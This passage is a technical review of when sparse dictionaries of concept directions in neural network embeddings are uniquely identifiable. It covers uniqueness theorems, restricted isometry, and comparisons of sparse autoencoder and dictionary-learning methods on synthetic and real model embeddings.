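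The reported gain of up to 29 percent comes from Shapes3D, which has six factors. Leemann and colleagues made pairs of factors correlated in the training images and trained four kinds of network, all variational autoencoders adapted to place one factor on each coordinate. They scored the results on uncorrelated images with DCI, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each direction predicts exactly one factor. When floor and background colour were correlated, the coordinates of one autoencoder, BetaVAE, scored 0.497, and DMA raised this by 29 percent to 0.641. But ICA reached 0.574 on the same embeddings despite the correlation, so DMA's advantage over ICA was about 12 percent. DMA or IMA gave the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. In the other, DMA lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.556.

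Which method scores better also depends on the amount of correlation. For an image classifier trained on Shapes3D without correlations, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. When two factors were fairly strongly correlated, ICA fell to 0.311 while DMA scored 0.392. Choosing between the methods would therefore require knowing how dependent the concepts are, which is hard to judge before finding them.

On the robot-arm photographs of MPI3D, where concepts affect only small parts of the picture, the advantage mostly disappeared. DMA or IMA came first in 7 of 12 combinations, often narrowly, and no method scored above 0.39. Leemann and colleagues attribute these results to the autoencoders, which reconstructed the arm and the objects poorly and so may never have encoded those factors. They also applied DMA to a classifier of bird photographs and found a direction running from black birds to white ones.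 That dataset has annotated attributes but no known generating factors, so the match with plumage colour shows that the direction is interpretable, but not whether it is one of the true concept directions.

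## When a sparse dictionary of concepts is unique

Independent component analysis cannot return every concept when there are more concepts than dimensions, so an analyst has to assume sparsity, meaning that each input contains only a few of the possible concepts. Even with this assumption, an embedding may have several sparse sets of loadings for a known dictionary. If the dictionary is unknown, several dictionaries may also fit the embeddings equally well.

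An embedding's support is the set of concepts with non-zero loadings in it, and s is the size of the largest support. The dictionary C still holds k unit-length directions in d dimensions, but now k is larger than d.

### Unique loadings for a known dictionary

Suppose a dictionary's atoms are four directions in a plane, c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0, 1), c₃ = (2, 1)/√5 and c₄ = (1, 2)/√5. The embedding (3, 3) then equals both 3c₁ + 3c₂ and √5c₃ + √5c₄. Both descriptions use two atoms and only positive loadings, so we cannot rule out either one by limiting the number of atoms to two or by banning negative loadings. The ambiguity would remain in a larger embedding space if these four directions still lay in one plane.

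Suppose two loading vectors z and z′ each have at most s non-zero entries and give the same embedding, so Cz = Cz′. Then C(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2s non-zero entries. If every set of 2s atoms is linearly independent, z − z′ must be zero and the loadings are unique. If some set of 2s atoms is dependent, moving half of the terms in the dependence to the other side gives two different sparse descriptions of one embedding. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so uniqueness requires 2s ≤ d, which allows only s = 1 in the plane.

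Checking every set of atoms is out of the question, since a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80. A cheaper test uses the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Write the inner products of any 2s atoms in a square table. The diagonal entries are 1, and each row has 2s − 1 other entries of size at most μ. If (2s − 1)μ < 1, the diagonal outweighs the rest of every row, which makes the table an invertible matrix and the atoms independent. Loadings are therefore unique whenever

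s < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example, μ is about 0.89 and the threshold about 1.06, so the test guarantees uniqueness only for single atoms.

This test is safe but overly strict. The Welch bound, which limits how close to perpendicular many vectors can be, implies that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0325. The threshold on the number of active atoms therefore cannot exceed 15.9 for any dictionary of this size. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs of this size with 40 active atoms, so the coherence test could not have certified that their loadings were unique.

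Restricted isometry is a less pessimistic condition because it considers sets of atoms instead of the worst pair. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Cz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2s non-zero entries. If δ < 1, no non-zero difference between two s-sparse sets of loadings can give the zero vector. The condition also limits the effect of errors. If two s-sparse sets of loadings both rebuild an embedding to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

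Many more directions than dimensions can satisfy this condition. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, for fixed s and δ, random directions satisfy the lower half of the condition with high probability once d exceeds a multiple of log k. The number of concepts can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a learned dictionary is not random, and verifying the condition for it would again require checking every set of atoms.

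### Unique dictionaries and varied supports

When the dictionary is unknown, identifying it requires concepts to occur in different combinations as well as sparsely. If jack-o'-lanterns and dark backgrounds always occur together, their embeddings determine at most the plane that the two directions span. Other pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well and use just as few atoms.

A one-sided dependence also causes trouble. Every dachshund is a dog, so the loading z₂ of "dachshund" is non-zero only when the loading z₁ of "dog" is. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0,

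z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)c₁ + z₂(c₂ − λc₁).

The loadings on the right-hand side are non-negative and are non-zero on exactly the same inputs as on the left. The same pictures therefore show a dachshund under each alternative, but the dachshund direction and the amount of "dog" in each picture differ.

The ambiguity in the concept directions disappears when concepts appear in varied combinations, called supports. Suppose each picture contains two concepts. The embeddings of pictures with an elephant and something pink fill part of one plane, and those with an elephant and a ball fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line along the elephant direction.

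Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published a uniqueness theorem for overcomplete dictionaries in 2006, and Hillar and Sommer proved another in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), by Charles Garfinkle and Christopher Hillar, covers noisy data. The proof for noiseless data generalises the argument about the two planes. Suppose a rival dictionary B also has k atoms and uses at most s of them per embedding, and any 2s of its atoms are linearly independent. The embeddings with a given support fill out an s-dimensional subspace, and each of them lies in the span of some s atoms of B. There are only finitely many such spans, and finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a whole subspace, so one of the spans must contain it. Both have dimension s,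 so they are equal. If two supports share only the elephant, their subspaces meet in the elephant line. The matching spans of B meet in the same line, so an atom of B must span that line.

### The atomic theory

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same k and s. In practice an analyst knows neither number, and an alternative dictionary might be smaller or sparser than the true one. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues covers many of these alternatives.

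Their postulate is that every embedding is exactly Cz, where z is non-negative and has at most s non-zero loadings, and C satisfies the lower half of restricted isometry. They also assume that the loadings are rich. For every set of s atoms, the loadings of inputs that use only those atoms must not fit inside finitely many smaller subspaces. They call a rival dictionary efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

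- It has k atoms and uses at most s of them per input, like the true dictionary.
- It uses fewer than s atoms per input, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than k atoms and uses fewer than 2s per input.

By the theorem, any efficient dictionary that reproduces all the embeddings exactly is the true one, apart from the order of its atoms. It follows that no exact dictionary can use fewer than s atoms per input, and that an exact dictionary with fewer atoms than the true one must use at least 2s atoms for some input.

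Peng and colleagues use an example to illustrate why sparsity favours the true atoms. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree", which describes both objects in one word. To describe a tree without a sidewalk, they must add a second word, "nosidewalk". Their vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and they need two words to describe a tree on its own instead of one.

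The proof for smaller dictionaries connects each true atom to the atoms of B that represent it. By Hall's marriage theorem, every true atom can have its own partner in B if every group of true atoms is connected to at least as many atoms of B. Groups of up to 2s true atoms meet this condition because they are independent. By richness, the span of any s true atoms lies within the span of a single set of atoms that B can use together. So if B uses fewer than 2s atoms per input, any group of up to s true atoms is connected to fewer than 2s atoms of B. Peng and colleagues prove in a new lemma that these two facts about small groups guarantee Hall's condition for groups of every size, so B must have at least k atoms. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the full versions, and verified the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

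For almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary must use far more than twice as many atoms for some input. A second theorem shows that a smaller dictionary with k′ atoms, where k′ is larger than d, must use at least 1 + (d − 1)(k − k′)/k atoms for some input. With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth fewer atoms must use at least 309 for some input, even if the true dictionary never uses more than 32.

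The theorem does not constrain dictionaries that use more than s atoms per input and are at least as large as the original. In the plane, for example, we can replace the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), scaled to length one. Every non-negative combination of the old pair is also a non-negative combination of the new pair, but an input with only the first concept now needs both atoms. Allowing just one more active atom can therefore make the dictionary non-unique, so the choice of sparsity matters as much as the choice of size.

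Richness is also a strong assumption. With 40 active atoms out of 4,096, it covers more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, far more than any dataset contains. Some of these combinations are impossible in principle, such as those that include "dachshund" but not "dog".

None of this shows that atoms exist. The postulate assumes an exact sparse dictionary, and the theorem shows only that if one exists, no other dictionary is efficient. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could take this strong uniqueness result as evidence against the postulate, because SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different features. They respond with another theorem, about undersized dictionaries, which yields testable predictions. Even if atoms exist, they are the units of the sparsest exact description, and the mathematics does not guarantee that people can name them.

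### Uniqueness with reconstruction error

Trained SAEs never reproduce embeddings exactly, so Nelson and colleagues ask for near-identifiability, which is statistical identifiability applied to SAEs. It requires independent runs to give nearly the same dictionary and loadings, up to order and sign.

The paper's first theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable loadings. It uses a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a subspace of only s dimensions, which creates the same problem as four directions in a plane. For any continuous encoder that uses at most s of these atoms per input, there is another continuous encoder with the same reconstruction error that activates different atoms on some inputs. Comparing dictionaries is therefore not enough to establish identifiability. The theorem does not show that real SAEs learn such dictionaries, because it only proves that one exists,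 and its example is extreme.

The second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the loadings are nearly identifiable. In place of full restricted isometry, it uses an approximate version that considers only combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Draw two inputs at random and combine their supports. The inequality must hold, with δ < 1, for all loadings on this combined set. The theorem makes three further demands on both SAEs:

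- For every atom, some two inputs share that atom and no other. For every pair of atoms, some two inputs contain one each and have no atoms in common.
- Within each observed support, the loadings spread over a region of positive volume.
- The reconstruction error stays below a small bound ε on every input.

It also assumes that the embeddings are bounded and that the loadings are the least-squares fit for their support. The proof adapts the intersecting-planes argument to allow for error. Approximate restricted isometry keeps the subspaces of different supports at a minimum angle from each other. If the error is low, each subspace of one SAE must lie close to a subspace of the other. Two supports that share one atom in the first SAE must then correspond to two supports that share one atom in the second. The remaining differences between the dictionaries and between the loadings shrink to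 zero as ε does.

Nelson and colleagues had to correct this theorem after their paper was accepted for publication. When they formalised the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they found that their original assumption about the spread of the loadings was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share a support in both SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed only a batch that shared a support in the first. The positive-volume condition guarantees the batch that the proof needs.

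The theorem is better read as a statement about the limit of small errors than as a guarantee for a trained SAE. For s = 40 and δ = 0.5, it requires ε to be below about 0.003ζ, where ζ measures how varied the loadings within a support are. The proof guarantees only a minute value of ζ, because it divides a volume by the number of possible supports, again more than 10⁹⁶, and raises a width derived from the result to the fortieth power. By comparison, the best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model rebuilt unit-length embeddings with a mean squared error of 0.148.

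Approximate restricted isometry does have the advantage that researchers can estimate it. For a set S of atoms, let G be the matrix of their inner products and λᵢ its eigenvalues. The smallest possible δ for that set is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared distance instead:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ(λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so δ is 0.6 and R is 0.36. For the four directions in a plane, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 1.2, 0 and 0. Because two of them are zero, the loadings are not unique.

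Calculating R for the combined supports of all pairs of inputs would take too much compute. Nelson and colleagues instead take one input at a time and choose the 2s atoms with the largest loadings, measured before the SAE discards all but s of them. These atoms tend to point in similar directions, so they are a hard case for the condition. They then estimate R by multiplying G by a random Gaussian vector, which avoids computing eigenvalues. The estimate takes little enough compute to be added to the training loss as a penalty, which yields the paper's "identifiable SAE".

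A low R is encouraging, but it does not establish the theorem's condition, because an average can hide a single pair of identical atoms. Suppose that two of 80 atoms are identical and all other pairs are perpendicular. The eigenvalues are 2, 0 and seventy-eight ones, so R is only 0.025, lower than any value that Nelson and colleagues report. Yet δ is 1, and the SAE can divide a loading between the two identical atoms in any proportion.

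### The true dictionary and the training objective

Even when the sparse dictionary is unique, training an SAE may favour a different one. An SAE minimises reconstruction error, and it computes loadings with a simple encoder instead of searching for the sparsest solution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE that uses the same matrix to encode and decode. If that matrix is the true dictionary C, the SAE computes the loadings of an embedding e as ReLU(Cᵀe), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since e = Cz, each entry of Cᵀe is the true loading of a concept plus interference from the other active concepts, in proportion to their inner products with that concept's direction.

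In one of their examples, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true loadings are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The embedding is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE computes the loadings (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second loading is 80 percent below its true value and the third is zero, although the reconstruction is perfect. Because the second and third concepts point in opposite directions, the embedding depends only on the difference between their loadings. No method could recover both loadings from this embedding alone, so the errors are not due to a flaw in the encoder.

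Interference disappears if only one concept is active at a time and no two directions have a positive inner product. The true dictionary then reconstructs every embedding exactly, so it is an optimum of the objective. Cui and colleagues prove this in the limit where each loading is almost always zero. The result covers only mild superposition, since at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive inner products. It doesn't cover their simulation, which had 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40.

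They also make two stronger claims that do not hold. One is that the true dictionary is optimal at any level of sparsity if its directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. They argue only that the gradient of the loss is zero there, which does not establish a minimum. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane are a counterexample. The true dictionary leaves an error whenever two of those concepts are active, while an SAE with the four atoms (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) reconstructs every point exactly. The other is that the optimum is unique under extreme sparsity when the SAE has as many atoms as there are concepts. But if the true directions are those four atoms, rotating them all by 45 degrees also gives zero error.

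The first counterexample works in any number of dimensions d. Without a limit on active atoms, a ReLU SAE with at least 2d atoms can reach zero error by using the coordinate axes and their opposites, whatever concepts produced the data. The objective can identify the true dictionary only if it also limits the number of active atoms tightly enough to exclude such solutions.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, instead prove that a particular training procedure finds the true directions. They first establish identifiability without knowing the number of concepts, but their result allows a rival dictionary to split a concept into several atoms, some positive combination of which points in nearly the concept's direction. Their conditions include a constant number of active concepts per input, nearly perpendicular directions, and rare co-occurrence. Among the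 inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contains any other given concept must be well below 1/√k, where k is the number of concepts. For 10,000 concepts, this means well below 1 percent, and "dog" and "dachshund" occur together far more often than that. In a simulation with 256 concepts, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√k, or about 6 percent.

The training procedure gives every SAE atom the same fixed negative bias, so that each responds to only a small fraction of inputs, and updates the atoms' directions by gradient descent. Chen and colleagues assume random Gaussian concept directions and concepts of roughly similar frequency and strength. They prove that, with high probability, every concept soon has at least one SAE atom almost parallel to it. To make the analysis tractable, they let the SAE's output shrink towards zero, so each atom learns independently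 of the others. The theorem therefore does not describe the minimum of the reconstruction error.

The theorem also requires an enormous SAE, with about a million atoms per concept if three equally strong concepts are active per input and each atom responds to 1 percent of inputs. It does not identify which of these atoms are correct. In simulations where the atoms did interact, three or fewer atoms per concept were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reconstruction term, which stops atoms from learning a concept that another atom already represents. Their proof leaves out this interaction.

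### Sparse probabilities instead of sparse loadings

All these results assume that an absent concept has a loading of zero. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different model, which builds on the earlier result that embeddings are approximately linear in the log-probabilities of hidden concepts. Under similar assumptions about tokens and contexts, it shows that an embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, rather than of every combination of concepts.

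In this model, a concept's loading is the log of its probability, so a loading near zero means that the concept is almost certainly present. A concept with probability 0.001 has a loading of about −6.9. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities rather than the loadings. They cite the theory of sparse dictionary learning to justify unmixing the concepts this way, but the uniqueness theorems in that theory require most of the loadings to be zero. When most concepts are absent, most loadings are far from zero, so the theorems do not apply without a further argument.

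## Whether trained sparse autoencoders find the true dictionary

The uniqueness theorems establish which dictionaries can rebuild every embedding exactly, but not whether training will find one. Gradient descent may stop at a different dictionary, and the encoder may pick the wrong atoms even when the dictionary is correct. Researchers can measure both errors in synthetic data, where they choose the concept directions. With real networks, they have to rely on indirect checks, such as training a sparse autoencoder twice and comparing the results.

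### From embedding to loadings and back

A standard TopK SAE processes an embedding e in four steps:

1. Subtract a learned offset b.
2. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix W, which has one row per atom. This gives a score for each of the k atoms.
3. Keep the s highest scores as loadings and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the loadings z by the dictionary C and add the offset back, which gives the rebuilt embedding ê = Cz + b.

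The first three steps are the encoder and the last is the decoder. Training adjusts W, C and b by gradient descent to reduce the squared error ‖e − ê‖². The researcher chooses k and s before training.

Other architectures differ mainly in the third step. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score and is trained with a penalty on the sum of the loadings. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. Matryoshka SAEs also train each of several nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the embedding on its own.

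The encoder scores all the atoms at once, which can cause errors when their directions are not perpendicular. Take the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the embedding (2, 1, 0), which contains two units of the first atom and one of the second. If W is the transpose of C, the scores are 2, 1 and 1.2. With s = 2, the encoder wrongly keeps the third atom instead of the second. Setting W to the inverse of C would avoid this error, and the inverse exists because the three atoms are linearly independent. With more atoms than dimensions, no choice of W can remove all the interference between atoms.

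### Measures of recovery and agreement

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first pair their atoms one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They then use three measures:

- Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between paired atoms.
- Loading correlation, usually abbreviated MCC, is the correlation between the loadings of two paired atoms across many inputs, averaged over all pairs.
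- Support overlap is the number of atoms active in both decompositions of an input, divided by the number active in either. If each uses 40 atoms, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share about 27.

These metrics measure recovery if one of the dictionaries is the true one, and agreement if both come from training runs. Low values should be compared with chance. Among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it, so a dictionary similarity of 0.18 is close to chance. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also measures the dictionary's directions and the choice of active atoms separately, because a low loading correlation does not show whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault.

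### High explained variance with few true concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated embeddings from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Concepts occurred independently, about 20 per embedding, with loadings close to 1. The researchers gave four SAE architectures the correct number of atoms and the correct average sparsity.

When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned atom. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the hard limit on active atoms, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

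In a second test, concept frequencies ranged from about one in 16 embeddings to one in 316,000. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the concepts and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered concepts were common. Under this distribution, the most common 8 percent of concepts account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. TopK's result looks better when measured by occurrences, since the most common 43 percent of concepts account for about 99 percent of them.

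### Random baselines on real embeddings

The true directions in a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard evaluations can at least distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on embeddings of 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They also trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its atoms at random directions while the encoder learns.
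- The soft-frozen decoder lets each atom move, but only as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- The frozen encoder keeps W random and learns only the thresholds and the atoms.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active atoms. Concept prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant atom; guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is high if swapping loadings changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

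| Version | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth evaluation, a language model described each atom from the inputs that activated it, and a second model used the description to predict further activations. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88.

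Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each evaluation, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Across repeated runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on editing.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. The frozen decoder has a trained encoder, and the description and prediction tests depend only on when atoms are active. An atom in the soft-frozen decoder can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to that starting direction. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. However, raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves much less room for learning, but lowered the editing score only to 0.681.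 The results do support the narrower conclusion that a good score on these evaluations is not evidence of a correct dictionary. Even the frozen encoder predicted concepts better than chance, probably because a few of its many random atoms happened to respond to them.

### Signed loadings, better conditioning and a multistep encoder

If the standard SAE is unreliable, a better design might help. Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE:

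- Signed loadings. The SAE keeps the s scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so a concept with positive and negative loadings no longer needs two opposite atoms.
- Better conditioning. A penalty on R, the measure of approximate restricted isometry, makes atoms that are active together more nearly perpendicular.
- A multistep encoder. Starting from zero, the encoder repeats the update z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(e − b)) five times, where AbsTopK is the signed selection rule. The learned matrix S lets the current loadings correct the scores of other atoms, so the encoder can reduce interference like that in the example above.

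The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) combines the first two changes, and a second version adds the third. The researchers trained several copies of each model with different random seeds. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per embedding. The real embeddings came from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image network. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the dictionary similarity between runs and the second is their support overlap.

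| Model | Synthetic | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
| With signed loadings | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
| iSAE with multistep encoder | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

The near-perfect scores on synthetic data measure agreement between runs, not recovery of the true dictionary. The runs probably did recover it, though, because the data contained no noise and the multistep version reconstructed them with an error of 0.001, using the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. According to the uniqueness theorems, a different dictionary could hardly do that. Dictionary similarity fell to 0.932 when the true directions were clustered, which makes them harder to tell apart.

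The synthetic test also favoured signed loadings, because its true loadings were both positive and negative. An SAE restricted to positive loadings would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent all the concepts, but it had only 4,096. The increase from 0.606 to 0.935 may therefore be weak evidence about networks in which concepts are only present or absent.

On real embeddings, the multistep version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but also the lowest agreement between runs. For a typical input, two runs on Pythia-160M shared about 22 of their 40 active atoms, compared with about 31 with signed loadings alone. The conditioning penalty helped a separate solver, which adds atoms one at a time, choose the same atoms from different runs' dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, this solver's support overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.472, while the SAE's own encoder became less consistent.

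Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement largely to optimisation, and add that the SAEs may be too small. Real embeddings also may not be exact sparse sums, in which case several dictionaries could fit them about equally well.

### One encoder pass or a separate search

Instead of training an encoder to predict loadings in one pass, an analyst can search for the best loadings of each embedding separately. The usual objective, with any offset already subtracted from e, is to find non-negative loadings that minimise

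½‖e − Cz‖² + λΣⱼzⱼ,

where a larger λ gives sparser loadings. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, starts with all loadings at zero. At each step, it computes what the current loadings leave unexplained and adjusts every loading to reduce that remainder. It then subtracts a small amount from each loading and sets negative values to zero. A momentum term speeds up convergence.

In the three-atom example with λ = 0.1, the solution is (1.9, 0.9, 0). The search picks the correct atoms because, after subtracting the first atom's contribution from the embedding, little remains for the third to fit. The penalty makes both loadings slightly too small, but refitting them without it gives the exact values, 2 and 1.

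Researchers call the encoder's shortcut amortised inference and the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond SAEs* by keeping trained dictionaries fixed and replacing the encoder with FISTA. They used synthetic data in 768 dimensions with about 60 active concepts per embedding. The better search helped little unless the dictionary was already good. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 atoms, whose dictionary had a similarity of 0.983 to the true one, FISTA raised the loading correlation from 0.833 to 0.975. With 12,288 atoms, dictionary similarity was only 0.367, and FISTA raised the loading correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

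Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar test and attribute the SAEs' poor results to their learned dictionaries. In their main comparison, SAEs reached loading correlations of about 0.15 to 0.4, and using FISTA with the same dictionaries made little difference. FISTA with the true dictionary reached at least 0.95 for every number of concepts they tried, up to 10,000. The exception was a TopK SAE trained on 100 concepts. Its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA reached about 0.87 with its dictionary.

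### Two results on learning the dictionary by search

Both teams also used FISTA during training, alternating between finding the loadings for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary for those loadings. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that their version, DL-FISTA, works well on small problems but that its loading correlation falls to about 0.3 for 10,000 concepts. Choi and colleagues report near-perfect recovery of both dictionary and loadings with Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). They tested it in 16 synthetic settings, combining four dictionary sizes (up to 12,288 concepts) with four degrees of imbalance in how often concepts occur.

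Differences in the amount of data could explain much of this disagreement. The main experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training embeddings with about 10 active concepts each, so when there were 5,000 concepts, each occurred only about 10 times. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, increasing the number of embeddings from 100 to 1,000 raised the occurrences per concept from about 10 to 100 and DL-FISTA's loading correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98. Choi and colleagues trained on a million embeddings. In their largest setting, each concept occurred almost 5,000 times on average, and even the rarest occurred nearly 500 times in the most unbalanced version.

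The loadings also differed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew them uniformly between 0 and 1, so some active concepts contributed almost nothing to the embedding. Choi and colleagues drew loadings mostly between 0.6 and 1.6.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, even with the true dictionary, FISTA recovers the loadings only if the number of dimensions d is above roughly 2s·ln(k/s). They tested this rule with at most 200 concepts, so it is only a rough guide for larger dictionaries.

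| Synthetic test | Concepts k | Active concepts s | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 203 | 100 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 concepts | 100 | 10 | 46 | 47 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 4,096 | 40 | 370 | 768 |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 60 | 472 | 768 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 60 | 639 | 768 |

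By this rule, even an analyst who knew the true directions might not have recovered the loadings in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Yet their TopK SAE found almost all the directions when concepts were equally common, so a dictionary can be learned below the rule's threshold.

The training procedures also differ. ConSDL refits the loadings without the penalty before each dictionary update and discourages similar atoms from being active together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe neither step. When Choi and colleagues removed both steps on Pythia-160M, 9,767 of 12,288 atoms never became active, and dictionary similarity between runs was 0.29. Restoring only the refitting left no dead atoms and raised the similarity to 0.84. Choi and colleagues also could not get stable results from DL-FISTA in their own settings, which suggests that more data would not have been enough. Neither team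 varied data and training procedure separately on the same problem, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

The studies also differ in their ordinary SAEs. In the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 100 concepts, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 percent of their atoms per input, although only 10 percent of the concepts were present. An SAE that uses so many atoms is not really solving for a sparse code, so its failure is weak evidence about how a well-tuned SAE would perform. Choi and colleagues adjusted the sparsity of their SAEs in each setting and still found that recovery collapsed as dictionaries grew.

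### What agreement between runs proves

ConSDL also made runs on real embeddings more consistent. Across two image networks and two language models, Choi and colleagues report an average dictionary similarity of 0.84 and an average loading correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six SAE methods, but only 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best method on each measure. The search slows training, which took about ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE with the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M.

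The main text credits iSAE, one of the six methods, to Hindupur and colleagues, but the appendix describes the signed loadings and conditioning penalty of Nelson and colleagues. The appendix doesn't mention a multistep encoder, so the comparison apparently used the simpler version without one. The two papers also used different layers, training texts and dictionary sizes, so their iSAE scores are not directly comparable.

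Agreement between runs can understate or overstate how well they recover the true directions, depending on whether the runs share errors. Suppose two runs each find a direction with cosine a to the true one, and their errors are unrelated. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine between the two directions they find is then about a², so an agreement of 0.81 would correspond to a recovery of 0.9. But if both runs make the same error, they can agree perfectly, however large that error is.

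In their synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with recovery, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for loadings. Each data point was one method in one setting, so some of the correlation probably arises because hard settings lower both scores, rather than because methods with higher agreement recover more within a setting.

More importantly, the correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 come from tests in which concepts occurred independently of one another. When concepts occur together, as "dog" and "dachshund" do, the training method may produce the same incorrect directions in every run.

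Redundant atoms can also raise agreement. On CLIP embeddings, removing ConSDL's similarity penalty raised dictionary similarity from 0.78 to 0.85, but about 5,600 of the 12,288 atoms were then near-duplicates, compared with almost none in the full method.

Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of atoms with a close match in the reference rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the atoms converge as data grow, but the proof assumes that the best solution is unique, so more data alone cannot settle whether the dictionary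 is identifiable.

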